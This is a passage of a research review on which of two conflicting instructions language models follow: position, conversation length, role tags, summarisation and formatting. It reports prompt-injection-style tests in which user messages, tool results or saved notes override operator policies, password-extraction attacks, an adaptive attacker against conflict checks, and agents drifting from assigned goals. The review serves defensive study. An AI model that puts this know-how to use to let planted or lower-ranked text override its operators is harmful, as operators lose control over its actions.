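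The later message's advantage held up better with full documents. When the conflict did not involve the operator, the later line won more than half the time in 25 of the 26 configurations. On gpt-oss, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than with bare lines. Each instruction still had its own message in these trials, so *WhoWins* does not test whether the first of two conflicting rules would win inside one realistic document.

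### Contradictions inside one prompt

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested longer prompts that contradict themselves in *ConInstruct*, and got the opposite result. They started with 100 requests for texts such as e-mails, stories and plans. GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, which brought the average prompt to 139 words. It then wrote further constraints that contradicted these, and human annotators corrected both sets. For instance, an e-mail that had to have exactly five sentences might also need at least ten.

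To test order, the researchers took 100 prompts for each of three kinds of conflict, over content, keywords and phrases. They placed the new constraint either before or after the one it contradicted. Both the original and the new constraint were more likely to be followed when they came later, so the effect can't be due to one set of constraints being easier.

The position of the task is one possible explanation. A *ConInstruct* prompt opens with the task, such as writing to a software developer to ask for a demonstration, and then lists the constraints. In *WhoWins*, whenever two lines shared a message, the task came after both. The Ladder trials showed that Qwen models favour the later line most when it follows the task. If the same is true within a message, the later constraint would win more often in *ConInstruct*. A version of the Boundary test with the task at the top of the shared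 message would check this directly, but Laddha and colleagues did not include one.

The studies differ in other ways that could matter. He and colleagues tested closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude as well as open ones. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply satisfied a constraint. It agreed with human annotators in 90 of 100 conflicting cases, which is good but leaves more room for error than a program that reads a field name. Models may also read a prompt written in a single voice differently from two lines, one of which is labeled as a saved note.

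PRIME, a 2026 benchmark by Javed, Fatimah and colleagues, also puts incompatible constraints in one user prompt. This design suits studying people who contradict themselves in a long request. The Boundary test showed that putting the same two lines in separate messages can change which one the model follows, so results from either benchmark may not apply to an agent that receives its instructions that way.

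*ConInstruct* also measured how often models tell the user about a conflict. When the prompt contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the requested text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, usually to ask what the user wanted. The models could often recognize a conflict when asked whether a prompt contained one. GPT-4o scored 84.9 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 on the F1 measure, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

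When the models were told to check for conflicts first, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the prompts with a conflict, but also on 40% of the prompts without one. In *WhoWins*, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines mentioned or hedged about the conflict. That figure leaves out replies that only asked a question, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude's 45%.

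### What the laboratories advise

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, published in April 2025, agrees with *ConInstruct*. It says that when two instructions conflict, the model usually follows the one closer to the end of the prompt. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't distinguish between instructions in one message and in several. The remark appears in a list of things to check when a prompt isn't working, where the first remedy is to look for the conflict and fix it.

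The same guide recommends putting instructions both before and after a long document, or only before it if they appear once. This is consistent with the remark about conflicts, because a model can apply instructions to a document most reliably when they come first and still favour the later of two instructions that disagree.

Anthropic recommends the reverse order for its own models. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises developers to put documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top, above the instructions, examples and question. An earlier Anthropic guide said that putting the question at the end could improve the quality of replies by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. The current long-context advice no longer includes that figure. Both companies describe what worked in tests of their own models, so a developer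 who changes supplier may need to rearrange the prompt.

Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4.1 advice, its newer *Using GPT-6.2* doesn't state which of two conflicting instructions the model tends to follow, but it does describe a change that affects their order. OpenAI's main programming interface has a separate field for instructions, and from GPT-6.2 onwards the service adds the contents of that field after the rest of the input. OpenAI now recommends using the field for guidance that applies only to the current request and putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the very beginning.

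This split exists because of prompt caching, in which the service reuses its earlier processing of a prompt's unchanged opening. A standing policy is easiest to reuse at the front, but that may not be where it has the most influence. In *WhoWins*, moving the operator's line from first to last raised its win rate by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss and by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3. These results may not hold for GPT-6.2, so a developer who moves a policy between the two places should test it again against conflicting requests.

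Repeating an instruction avoids having to choose between the beginning and the end. OpenAI advises putting instructions at both ends of a long document. For Claude Fable 5.1 working as an agent over many rounds of tool calls, Anthropic recommends that the developer send a system message after each round of results, repeating the instruction to make independent calls in parallel. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* suggests a short reminder every several turns when an application has given the model standing permission for something expensive, such as launching several agents.

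These recommendations are mainly meant to keep an instruction in effect over a long task, and neither company reports how well repetition works against a conflicting instruction. The timing of reminders could matter a great deal for models that favour later messages. A reminder after every round of tool results puts the developer's instruction last each time the model decides what to do next, whereas a reminder every several turns allows a web page or file to supply the most recent instruction in between.

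## What happens when a long conversation separates the instructions?

In *WhoWins*, the conflicting lines were only a few messages apart. In a real conversation, the operator's policy may be dozens of messages back by the time the user asks for something it forbids. Models generally break an early system instruction more often after a longer conversation, even when the messages in between are unrelated to it. Length itself may not be the cause, because a longer conversation also contains more requests and more examples of the model granting them.

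### Harmless turns between the two instructions

Kariyappa and Suh built IHEval-Long by taking conflicts from *IHEval* and changing only the distance between the conflicting instructions. They put the system message first and the conflicting user message last, with 0, 4 or 8 turns of ordinary chat from a public dataset in between. A turn is a user message and its reply. At each distance, the benchmark has 541 conflicts over rules that a program can check, such as letter case, the number of bullet points or a forbidden word. Another 1,860 are safety conflicts, in which the user tries to extract protected text or get around a rule that protects it.

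The researchers ran three reasoning models (Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) once on each example. A program graded the replies. For each failure, a language model read the reasoning and picked which of the three steps went wrong first, identification, resolution or carrying out the decision.

Failures generally became more common as more turns separated the instructions, especially for the checkable rules, and their causes changed. When Qwen failed with no turns inserted, it had usually identified both instructions but resolved the conflict wrongly. With more turns in between, it failed mainly because it didn't identify the relevant instruction. Gemma's failures shifted the same way, though they were relatively rare.

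The pattern was different in the safety conflicts. Gemma remained highly compliant at every distance. Qwen failed more often, mainly because it ranked the instructions wrongly. Claude's failures rose modestly, and in most of them it decided correctly in its reasoning but wrote a reply that contradicted that decision. Helping a model find the system message would do little to prevent failures like Claude's.

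The number of identification failures may be too high. Under Kariyappa and Suh's definition, a model that mentions both instructions but misses the conflict between them has failed at resolution, yet their scoring procedure counts this as an identification failure. Some of the shift in Qwen and Gemma could therefore come from overlooking the conflict rather than overlooking the rule.

### A request for French

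Gemma's compliance with the system message declined much more steeply in a smaller experiment. The system message had ten sentences of general guidance, including "Only respond in English." The last user message was a request to rewrite the model's previous response in French. Gemma followed the system message 61.7% of the time after one inserted turn and never after eight.

Kariyappa and Suh also asked Gemma about the conflict. In one version, they used a new system message at the end of the conversation to ask whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. In another, they let Gemma reply to the user first, then used the new system message to ask whether that reply had violated such an instruction. Gemma answered both questions almost perfectly, even in the conversations where it always wrote French.

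So after eight turns, Gemma could still find the English rule and apply the ranking when asked to look for a conflict, but it didn't do so when the user just asked for French. This fits McMillan's suggestion that a model is less likely to follow a standing rule because no question directs it back to the rule.

The result does not show that Gemma noticed the conflict while it was writing in French. The extra question came at the end, mentioned higher-priority instructions and gave the model nothing else to do, and any of these could have helped it spot the conflict. Every conversation in this experiment also contained a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would have got a perfect score. Gemma probably wasn't doing that, because a similar check on IHEval-Long gave a false alarm on only 1 of 541 compatible requests.

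Imitation might explain part of the decline, because the inserted replies were examples of the model doing what the user had just asked. But if those replies were in English, copying their language would have helped Gemma follow the rule. The experiment varied the number of turns but not their content, so it can't separate these effects.

### Checking the request or the draft

Models often identify a conflict between instructions when asked, so Kariyappa and Suh built two checks that prompt the model to look for one every time. Both checks use the same model that writes the reply.

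The input check runs in parallel with the main reply and looks for a conflict between the latest message and earlier, higher-ranking instructions. If it finds one, the software discards the reply, adds a warning after the message and has the model start again. The draft check reviews the finished reply and has the model rewrite it if it violates a higher-ranking instruction. Unlike the input check, it can catch cases where the model reasoned correctly but wrote the wrong thing.

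The table gives the range across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The draft check also tests whether the request contains a conflict, and its detection and false-alarm rates are for that test.

| | Input check | Draft check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected, checkable rules | 98.2–99.6% | 88.7–97.6% |
| Conflicts detected, safety | 79.3–96.1% | 73.5–94.0% |
| False alarms, checkable rules | 0.2–12.2% | 0–13.9% |
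| False alarms, safety | 0.1–0.4% | 0–20.8% |
| Increase in median response time (Gemma only) | 17% | 48% |

Claude had the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate in every comparison. For requests without a conflict, the median response time rose from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with the input check and 69.4 with the draft check. Requests with a conflict would take longer, because the model has to rewrite its reply.

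The draft check reduced violations of the checkable rules by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. A fixed reminder of the instruction hierarchy, placed after the user's message, also helped a lot, and the input check helped more because it described the specific conflict. Results on safety were more mixed. The fixed reminder sometimes made Claude perform worse, and the checks often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect.

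Kariyappa and Suh also tested the checks against an attacker that could learn from its failures. They used a long version of IH-Challenge, a dataset made for training models on the hierarchy, with eight turns of chat before the attack. Gemma was the attacker and had up to eight attempts at each of 160 examples. The input check cut successful attacks by 56% when Gemma was also the target and by 45% when GPT-5.3 was. The draft check cut them by 49% and 30%, respectively. Both checks made less difference for Claude. In nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, the input check had detected the conflict, so the model received the warning but didn't change its behavior.

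Checking drafts can also help when nobody is attacking the model. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had models build websites over ten rounds of requests, and later code often overwrote features that users had asked for earlier. Adding an agent that tried out each version of the site, compared it with all the past instructions and reported any faults reduced the share of lost features from between 8.0% and 28.2% to nearly zero. The requests were not designed to contradict one another, so the result is about whether models keep following earlier instructions, not how they choose between conflicting ones.

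### Rules that a model can recite but does not follow

Like Gemma, other models can often identify the rule they are breaking. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, followed by related requests that did not repeat it. When a reply failed, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to list its current rules. Of 875 replies, 79 failed, and the model could state the rule in 70 of those cases (88.6%). Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without that model.

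These failures had little to do with the length of the conversation, at least at first. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test with the other six models, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three replies out of 72. For rules about numbers, the models could always recite the rule at turn 50 but followed it in only 19 of 24 replies. All five failures involved counting something in the reply itself, which a model that counts badly could get wrong on the first turn too.

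Other results suggest a larger decline. In a separate test of 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. *SEQUOR* (2026) also found that accuracy fell by up to 12% over 50 turns when the model had just one rule to follow, and that models performed worse when users kept adding rules.

The content of the user's messages during those turns seems to matter more than the number of turns. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to develop research proposals from briefs with five to eight fixed constraints. In one version, the user just wrote "Continue," while in another, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. Language models then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it met the constraints.

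Proposals written in a single turn averaged 3.77. The average fell to 3.66 after six neutral turns and to 3.45 after six turns with pressure. The extra turns account for at most about a third of the decline under pressure, because a stricter judge scored one model's neutral proposals, which would have lowered the neutral average.

The models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly. By one judge's ratings, they restated a constraint correctly but departed from it in anywhere from 7.9% (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of pressured proposals. Most of these proposals stretched a constraint rather than plainly violating it. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals they checked and 36.6% of the pressured ones.

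Kruthof's experiment is closer to an instruction conflict than Zhu and Yuan's main test, where a model could satisfy every request and still follow the rule. In Kruthof's experiment, a request for another component doesn't directly contradict the spending limit, but it makes the limit harder to respect.

Zhu and Yuan also ran a smaller test in which the user withdrew or changed the original rule. The models kept following the old rule in only one of 35 conversations. When the researchers added a reminder that still contained the old rule, the models followed it in 26 of 35. Repeating an instruction at every turn had recovered 62% of lost compliance in their other tests, but an outdated reminder can override the user's newer instruction.

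### Length, steps and past behavior

A longer conversation can contain more text, more turns and more steps that could go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate their effects with tasks such as tracking account balances through up to 32 operations. Nine models received the operations one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of a correct final answer fell by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with a single prompt. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

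That conclusion is too strong, because shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work. Losing that work could have hurt performance even if a long context is harmful too. The tasks also contain no conflicting instructions, so they don't measure obedience.

Success on this kind of task falls with the number of steps even if the model is equally reliable throughout. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete 85% of eight-step tasks and 52% of 32-step tasks. This effect can't explain why Gemma stopped following the English rule, since Kariyappa and Suh scored a single reply at the end. It also can't explain the decline from function to function in McMillan's coding sessions, because each function was scored separately.

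Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length more directly in *Technical Report*, using agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system message told the agent to minimize carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first until it reached a target. Agents often failed to return fully to the emissions goal, and they did worse after a longer profit phase.

The researchers then replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. With one exception, the agents departed from their goal much less, and lengthening the message had only a small effect. In another version, the researchers kept the user messages but replaced the agents' past actions with random strings. The agents did worse as these strings accumulated, which suggests they were copying the pattern of their earlier replies.

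Arike and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. A message that repeats one token may also be easier to ignore than real conversation. Still, a result from actual instruction conflicts fits the idea that past behavior matters. *IHDec* (2026) reports that performance on *IHEval* was worst in multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the system message twice, and links this to a history that reinforced the user's requested format.

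An extra turn may do little on its own. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents that had stopped working received either a turn containing only a marker or no further message. Rule violations differed statistically significantly in only one of ten comparisons across five models. Most of the effect of prompting an agent again seems to come from the sentence telling it to continue.

A common view is that a growing conversation history dilutes an instruction's influence. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, and their system keeps lasting instructions at the front of every prompt. Removing that fixed section lowered the system's adherence score from 8.18 to 1.95. But the system includes only the past turns that resemble the current request, so without the fixed section the instructions may often have been missing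 from the context altogether. The drop is therefore weak evidence for dilution.

### How long were the tested conversations?

Most of these conversations were far shorter than a current model can handle. Kariyappa and Suh report the number of turns but not tokens, though eight ordinary chat turns probably come to a few thousand tokens. Zhu and Yuan's conversations reached roughly 1,700 to 2,000 tokens by turn 12 and, at the same rate, would reach about 8,000 by turn 50.

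The stock-trading experiments are longer, with some runs exceeding 100,000 tokens. In one setting, the agent received news stories and emails from stakeholders who wanted the opposite of its system goal, but none of these directly instructed it to change that goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test and found that newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. Many of the same models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already strayed from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant to drift.

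Menon and colleagues also tested a direct conflict, in which a user message immediately after the system message asked for the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system message in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking mode usually followed the user, even though both had resisted the indirect pressure. We therefore can't predict how a model will handle two explicit instructions from how well it resists pressure over a long session.

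In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text to harmful requests, or 800,000 for one model. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 40% or less. Grok also scored zero on harmless tasks at that length, so its lower refusal rate may reflect a general breakdown. The requests conflicted with the models' safety training rather than with another instruction in the context.

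| Study | What competes with the instruction or goal | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Suh | A contradictory user message | 8 inserted turns |
| Zhu and Yuan, main test | Nothing that contradicts it | 12 turns, with extensions to 50 |
| Kruthof | Requests that make the constraints harder to respect | 6 turns |
| Mittal | Nothing; the test measures task success | 32 steps |
| Arike and colleagues | Indirect pressure or an earlier temporary goal | Over 100,000 tokens |
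| Hadeliya and colleagues | No second instruction; the test measures refusals | 800,000 tokens |

None of these studies tests two contradictory instructions placed 100,000 tokens apart. Gemma's results after eight turns don't reliably predict what happens at that distance, because they come from one model and one pair of instructions, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

In a deployed agent, the earlier instruction may no longer be in the context by then. When a session grows too long, many agents replace its history with a summary, a process called compaction. In real sessions with coding agents, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from cases where a rule stays in the context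 but loses influence. Developers who see an agent break a rule late in a session should first check whether the last summary kept the rule, because checking the context for conflicting instructions won't reveal one that was deleted.

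## Do role tags decide who is obeyed?

On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, a developer tag gives an operator's policy a large advantage in some tasks. On the Qwen models, a system tag usually does little to protect a policy, and in tasks that involve tools, a policy sent first does worse with the tag than without it.

### Accuracy under conflict in IHEval

*IHEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ranks four sources of instructions from highest to lowest priority: system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. Its 3,538 examples cover nine tasks involving formatting rules, password protection, tool use, and ordinary language work such as extraction and translation.

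Each task has an aligned version and a conflict version. In the password tasks, for example, the system message tells the model to grant access only to someone who enters the right password. The user just tries a password in the aligned version, but in the conflict version tries to trick the model into writing "Access Granted" or revealing the system message. The table gives average scores for six of the 13 models in the study, all from 2024.

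| Model | One merged message | Separate roles, aligned | Separate roles, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Every model did much worse when instructions conflicted. In most failures, the model carried out the lower-ranking instruction, though some models tried to combine the two. For example, when one instruction was to extract verbs and the other was to translate into Spanish, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

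Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did best because OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy. However, its average combines very different results across tasks. When instructions conflicted, it scored 99.7 on classification but 38.3 on generating text.

The wording of the instructions also affected the scores, which it shouldn't if a model ranks instructions by source. In the text-generation task, the average score across models was 28.3 when both instructions were mildly worded. It rose to 50.6 when the system message insisted on its own task and nothing else, and fell to 10.4 when only the user's message did so. Stating the full ranking in the system message hardly helped. It raised Llama's average from 14.0 to 17.1 and lowered GPT-4o's score on the language tasks from 71.7 to 65.7.

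One part of the benchmark suggests that position contributed to these results. In two-turn conversations about formatting rules, models averaged 17.7 when the system message contained the rule and both user messages contradicted it. They averaged 84.2 when the rule to follow was in the latest user message and the conflicting instruction came earlier. Zhang and colleagues expected the higher score, since training usually teaches models to go along when a user changes a request. A low score in the main conflict test could therefore come from ignoring roles, favoring later text, or both.

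Newer models do much better on similar tests. Kariyappa and Suh found that Gemma-4-31B-IT had relatively few failures on conflicts taken from *IHEval*. On McCauley, Kan and Martin's *IH-Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 98% to 100% for following the system message over the user, compared with 80% to 94% for GPT-4o.

Models still score low on some new tests, but not always because they followed the wrong source. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) gave models two text-processing tasks, one in the system message and one in the user message, each to be applied to the other message. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user message inside XML tags, while the user message asked it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Six recent models produced exactly the text that the system message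 required in only 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. Qwen3.6-27B scored lowest, but in 97.5% of its failures it chose the system message's task and carried it out incorrectly.

### The same policy with and without the tag

In the Operator test, Laddha and colleagues used the four *WhoWins* layouts, which vary whether a policy is sent with its real role or only a label, and whether it comes first or last. On gpt-oss, the real role was the developer message. The conflicting instruction came from the user, a tool result or a saved note.

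The table shows how often the policy won in four of the 26 configurations.

| Model | Real role, first | Label only, first | Real role, last | Label only, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 8.95% | 25.24% | 50.89% | 67.99% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 22.17% | 28.98% | 69.17% | 66.53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, thinking on | 42.28% | 47.06% | Not possible | 60.10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.86% | 67.89% | 87.63% | 54.23% |

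When a policy came at the start of the conversation, all 24 Qwen configurations followed it over a competing instruction less often if it was in the system message than if it was in labelled user text. The difference was 5 to 38 percentage points. On gpt-oss, putting an opening policy in the system message instead of labelled user text made little difference on average, but gpt-oss followed the policy less often in some tasks and more often in others.

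Laddha and colleagues compared how often the policy won in three groups of tasks. In the first, the model had to call a tool or write a file; in the second, take steps in a certain order or decide whether to carry out an action; and in the third, format its output. The next table shows how many percentage points the real role added to the policy's win rate, compared with the label alone, when the policy came first.

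| Model | Tool calls and file writes | Step order and refusal | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | −48.75 | −12.19 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | −6.41 | −3.48 | −3.95 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, thinking on | −12.14 | −0.13 | +12.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −10.96 | +19.27 | +11.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −14.15 | +25.52 | +13.86 |

In tool and file-write tasks, the real role lowered the policy's win rate in all 26 configurations, by 6.41 to 48.75 points. The researchers noticed this pattern in half of the scenarios and then tested it on the other half. It held in both halves for 25 of the 26 configurations.

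This is awkward for developers, because an agent can do the most damage through tool calls and file writes. Suppose an operator's system message says to save files in one folder and a later note names another. These models would have been more likely to follow the operator's instruction if it had been in a user message, which officially has less authority.

### Tool descriptions beside the policy

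The role tag may not cause this loss. The chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy sent first in its real role sits beside them, while the labelled version comes after them in a separate message. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their comparison.

Placement could matter for at least two reasons, though the experiment tests neither. A one-line policy might be easier to overlook beside a block of technical descriptions. The model might also treat "Measure with cov_branch" as information about its tools when it appears beside their descriptions, but as a request when it appears in a user message.

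The format tasks offer some evidence that the tool descriptions are involved. These tasks give the model no tools for doing the job, and the real role clearly hurt none of the 26 configurations. It clearly helped gpt-oss and two of the Qwen 3.5 configurations. However, whenever the conflicting instruction came from a tool result, the context still described the tool that had returned it.

But format tasks differ from the others in more than their tools. In a format task, the model follows the policy through how it writes its reply, whereas the first tool call is a single decision at the start of the work. The explanation also only partly fits the ordering and refusal tasks, which do provide tools. In most Qwen configurations, the policy's win rate in these tasks fell with the system tag, which fits the explanation. On gpt-oss, however, the developer tag raised the win rate by 19 to 26 points,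 so having tool descriptions nearby is not enough to cancel the tag's advantage on gpt-oss.

Adding a few unused tools to the format tasks would test this directly. If the tool descriptions cause the loss, a policy in the system message should start losing there too.

The late layouts on Qwen 3 avoid the problem. The template keeps the tool descriptions in the first system message, so a policy sent last is separate from them whether it has a system tag or only a label. The tag still helped little. The labelled version did clearly better in six of the ten Qwen 3 configurations, the tagged version did better in one, and the other three showed no clear difference. Coming last did help, but a policy in the system role still won a majority in only three configurations.

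On the two gpt-oss models, putting the policy last helped only when it also had the developer tag. A policy sent last as a developer message won about 88% of the time on both models, while the same text with only a label won 54% to 63% of the time. Moving the labelled version from first to last lowered its win rate by 2 to 16 percentage points. The tag therefore affects these models in a way that neither the label nor the position explains.

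OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which fits this result. But gpt-oss and Qwen also use different chat formats, so the result doesn't prove that the training caused the difference between them. The 88% also leaves out the many gpt-oss replies that followed neither instruction.

### What chat templates allow

Qwen 3.5's template rejects a late system message, which is why its row above is marked "Not possible". Qwen 3 accepts one anywhere in the conversation, and gpt-oss accepts a later developer message.

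Other models have had stricter limits. When Zhang and colleagues built *IHEval*, Google's Gemma 2 didn't support system messages, and Mistral's format didn't distinguish them from user messages. Gemma 3 has no separate role for tool results. An application can still list an operator's policy or a tool result as a separate message, but these models receive no special marker identifying it.

When a template rejects a message, the problem is visible. If the template silently dropped or renamed the message instead, the model would seem to ignore an instruction it never received in that form. To guard against this, Laddha and colleagues checked every request before sending it and blocked any that the template would have changed.

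The limits also affect how a developer can repeat a policy during a long session. Anthropic recommends system messages in the middle of a conversation for some of its models, but a developer using Qwen 3.5 with its standard template would have to put the reminder in a user message. A labelled reminder can still work there, although the label is easy to forge. On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with thinking on, a labelled policy sent last won 60.10% of the time, compared with 42.28% for one sent first in the system message. On the smallest Qwen 3.5 model with thinking off, the rates were similar, at 42.17% and 43.10%.

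### Information about the user

Role can also matter when nothing in the context conflicts. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models the user's identity in either the system message or a user message. They tested 50 identities, including religions, political views and health conditions. For each identity, they asked the model to write 200 words about every group on the list, and a separate program rated how negative each description was.

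They then measured how much the description of a group changed with the reader:

> bias for a group = most negative rating for any reader − least negative rating for any reader

For instance, if a model described centrists with a negativity of 0.7 to socialists and 0.1 to the group that got the mildest description, the bias for centrists would be 0.6. Averaged over all groups, the bias was higher for five of the six models when the system message gave the user's identity than when the user stated it. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and almost zero (−0.003) for GPT-4o mini. When the system message said the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain an unequal status quo. When the user said so directly, it described centrists neutrally.

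In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when told in the system message that the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when told by the user. The two rankings put five of the six pairs in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system message moved the rankings further from those the model gave with no information about the user.

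Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to where the information appears, but the wording also changed. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system message stated who the user was and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity." That instruction could easily make a model adopt the user's point of view. Some replies began as if the model belonged to the group, with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition." To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers would have needed to put the system message's two sentences in a user message.

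### Identical text in different roles

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the text the same and changed its role. They inserted a mistake, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own earlier reasoning and then asked the model to check the work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the mistake as a user message, a calculator's result or a memory note in the system message. They counted how often the model explicitly pointed out the mistake and rejected it. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each.

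Repeating the mistake in an external role, such as a user message or memory note, usually made the model much more likely to flag it. On math problems, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the mistake when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 60.0% of the time when a user message repeated it and 86.7% when a memory note did. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% with either a user message or a memory note. At least one external role produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations.

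The study's main comparison overstates the effect of role, because the mistake appeared once in the baseline and twice in the other conditions. Repeating a claim just before asking a model to check it may draw attention to the claim, whatever its role. A further test with Qwen2.5-72B supports this concern, since setting the repeated claim apart with brackets or other markers, without a role tag, produced part of the increase. The role tag added more.

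Comparing the external roles with one another is fairer, since each condition contains the same extra copy. The role still made a large difference on some models. Llama 3.3 70B flagged the mistake in 60.0% of math problems when it came from the user but only 3.3% when it came from the calculator, while Phi-4 flagged it in 93.3% in both cases. A memory note worked best for most of the math tests, and a user message worked best for the generated logic puzzles. Even these comparisons don't completely isolate the tag's effect, because the calculator's name and the memory markers also indicate where the claim came from.

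These results don't measure obedience directly. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so moving the claim to another role made them point out the mistake more often but didn't make their final answers more accurate. When the wrong claim came from an external role, the models adopted it at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed that resistance.

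## Do delimiters, markdown and XML tags change which instruction is followed?

Formatting can change a model's performance on a task, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Hardly anyone has tested whether it changes which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The chat template adds role tags, but headings, bold type, capitals, code fences and XML tags are ordinary text that anyone can type. These marks may still affect how a model treats a passage, as brackets and similar markers did in the self-correction experiments.

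Formatting can make a model more accurate without changing which of two conflicting instructions it follows. That changes only if the formatting helps one instruction more than the other. Suppose headings help a model find the rules in a long prompt. The snake_case rule and the camelCase rule would both become easier to find, and the model might still follow the operator's rule 60% of the time.

### Formatting and accuracy

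In the best-known early study, Sclar and colleagues changed only the spacing, separators and capital letters in prompts, and some models' accuracy moved by up to 76 points, as Eliav (2026) recounts in *Prompt Design at Scale*. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), He, Rungta and colleagues tested larger changes by giving OpenAI's models the same content as plain text, as markdown (which uses hash signs for headings and asterisks for bold type) and in the data formats JSON and YAML.

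On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with JSON prompts (59.7%) and worst with markdown (50.0%). The order was reversed for a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 81.2% with markdown and 73.9% with JSON, its best and worst formats. The biggest gap was for a version of GPT-4, which solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems with plain text and 22.0% with JSON, although the researchers concluded that larger models are less sensitive to format.

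In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the examples in few-shot prompts, which give the model several solved examples before the real question. They tried a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separator, in percentage points.

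| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

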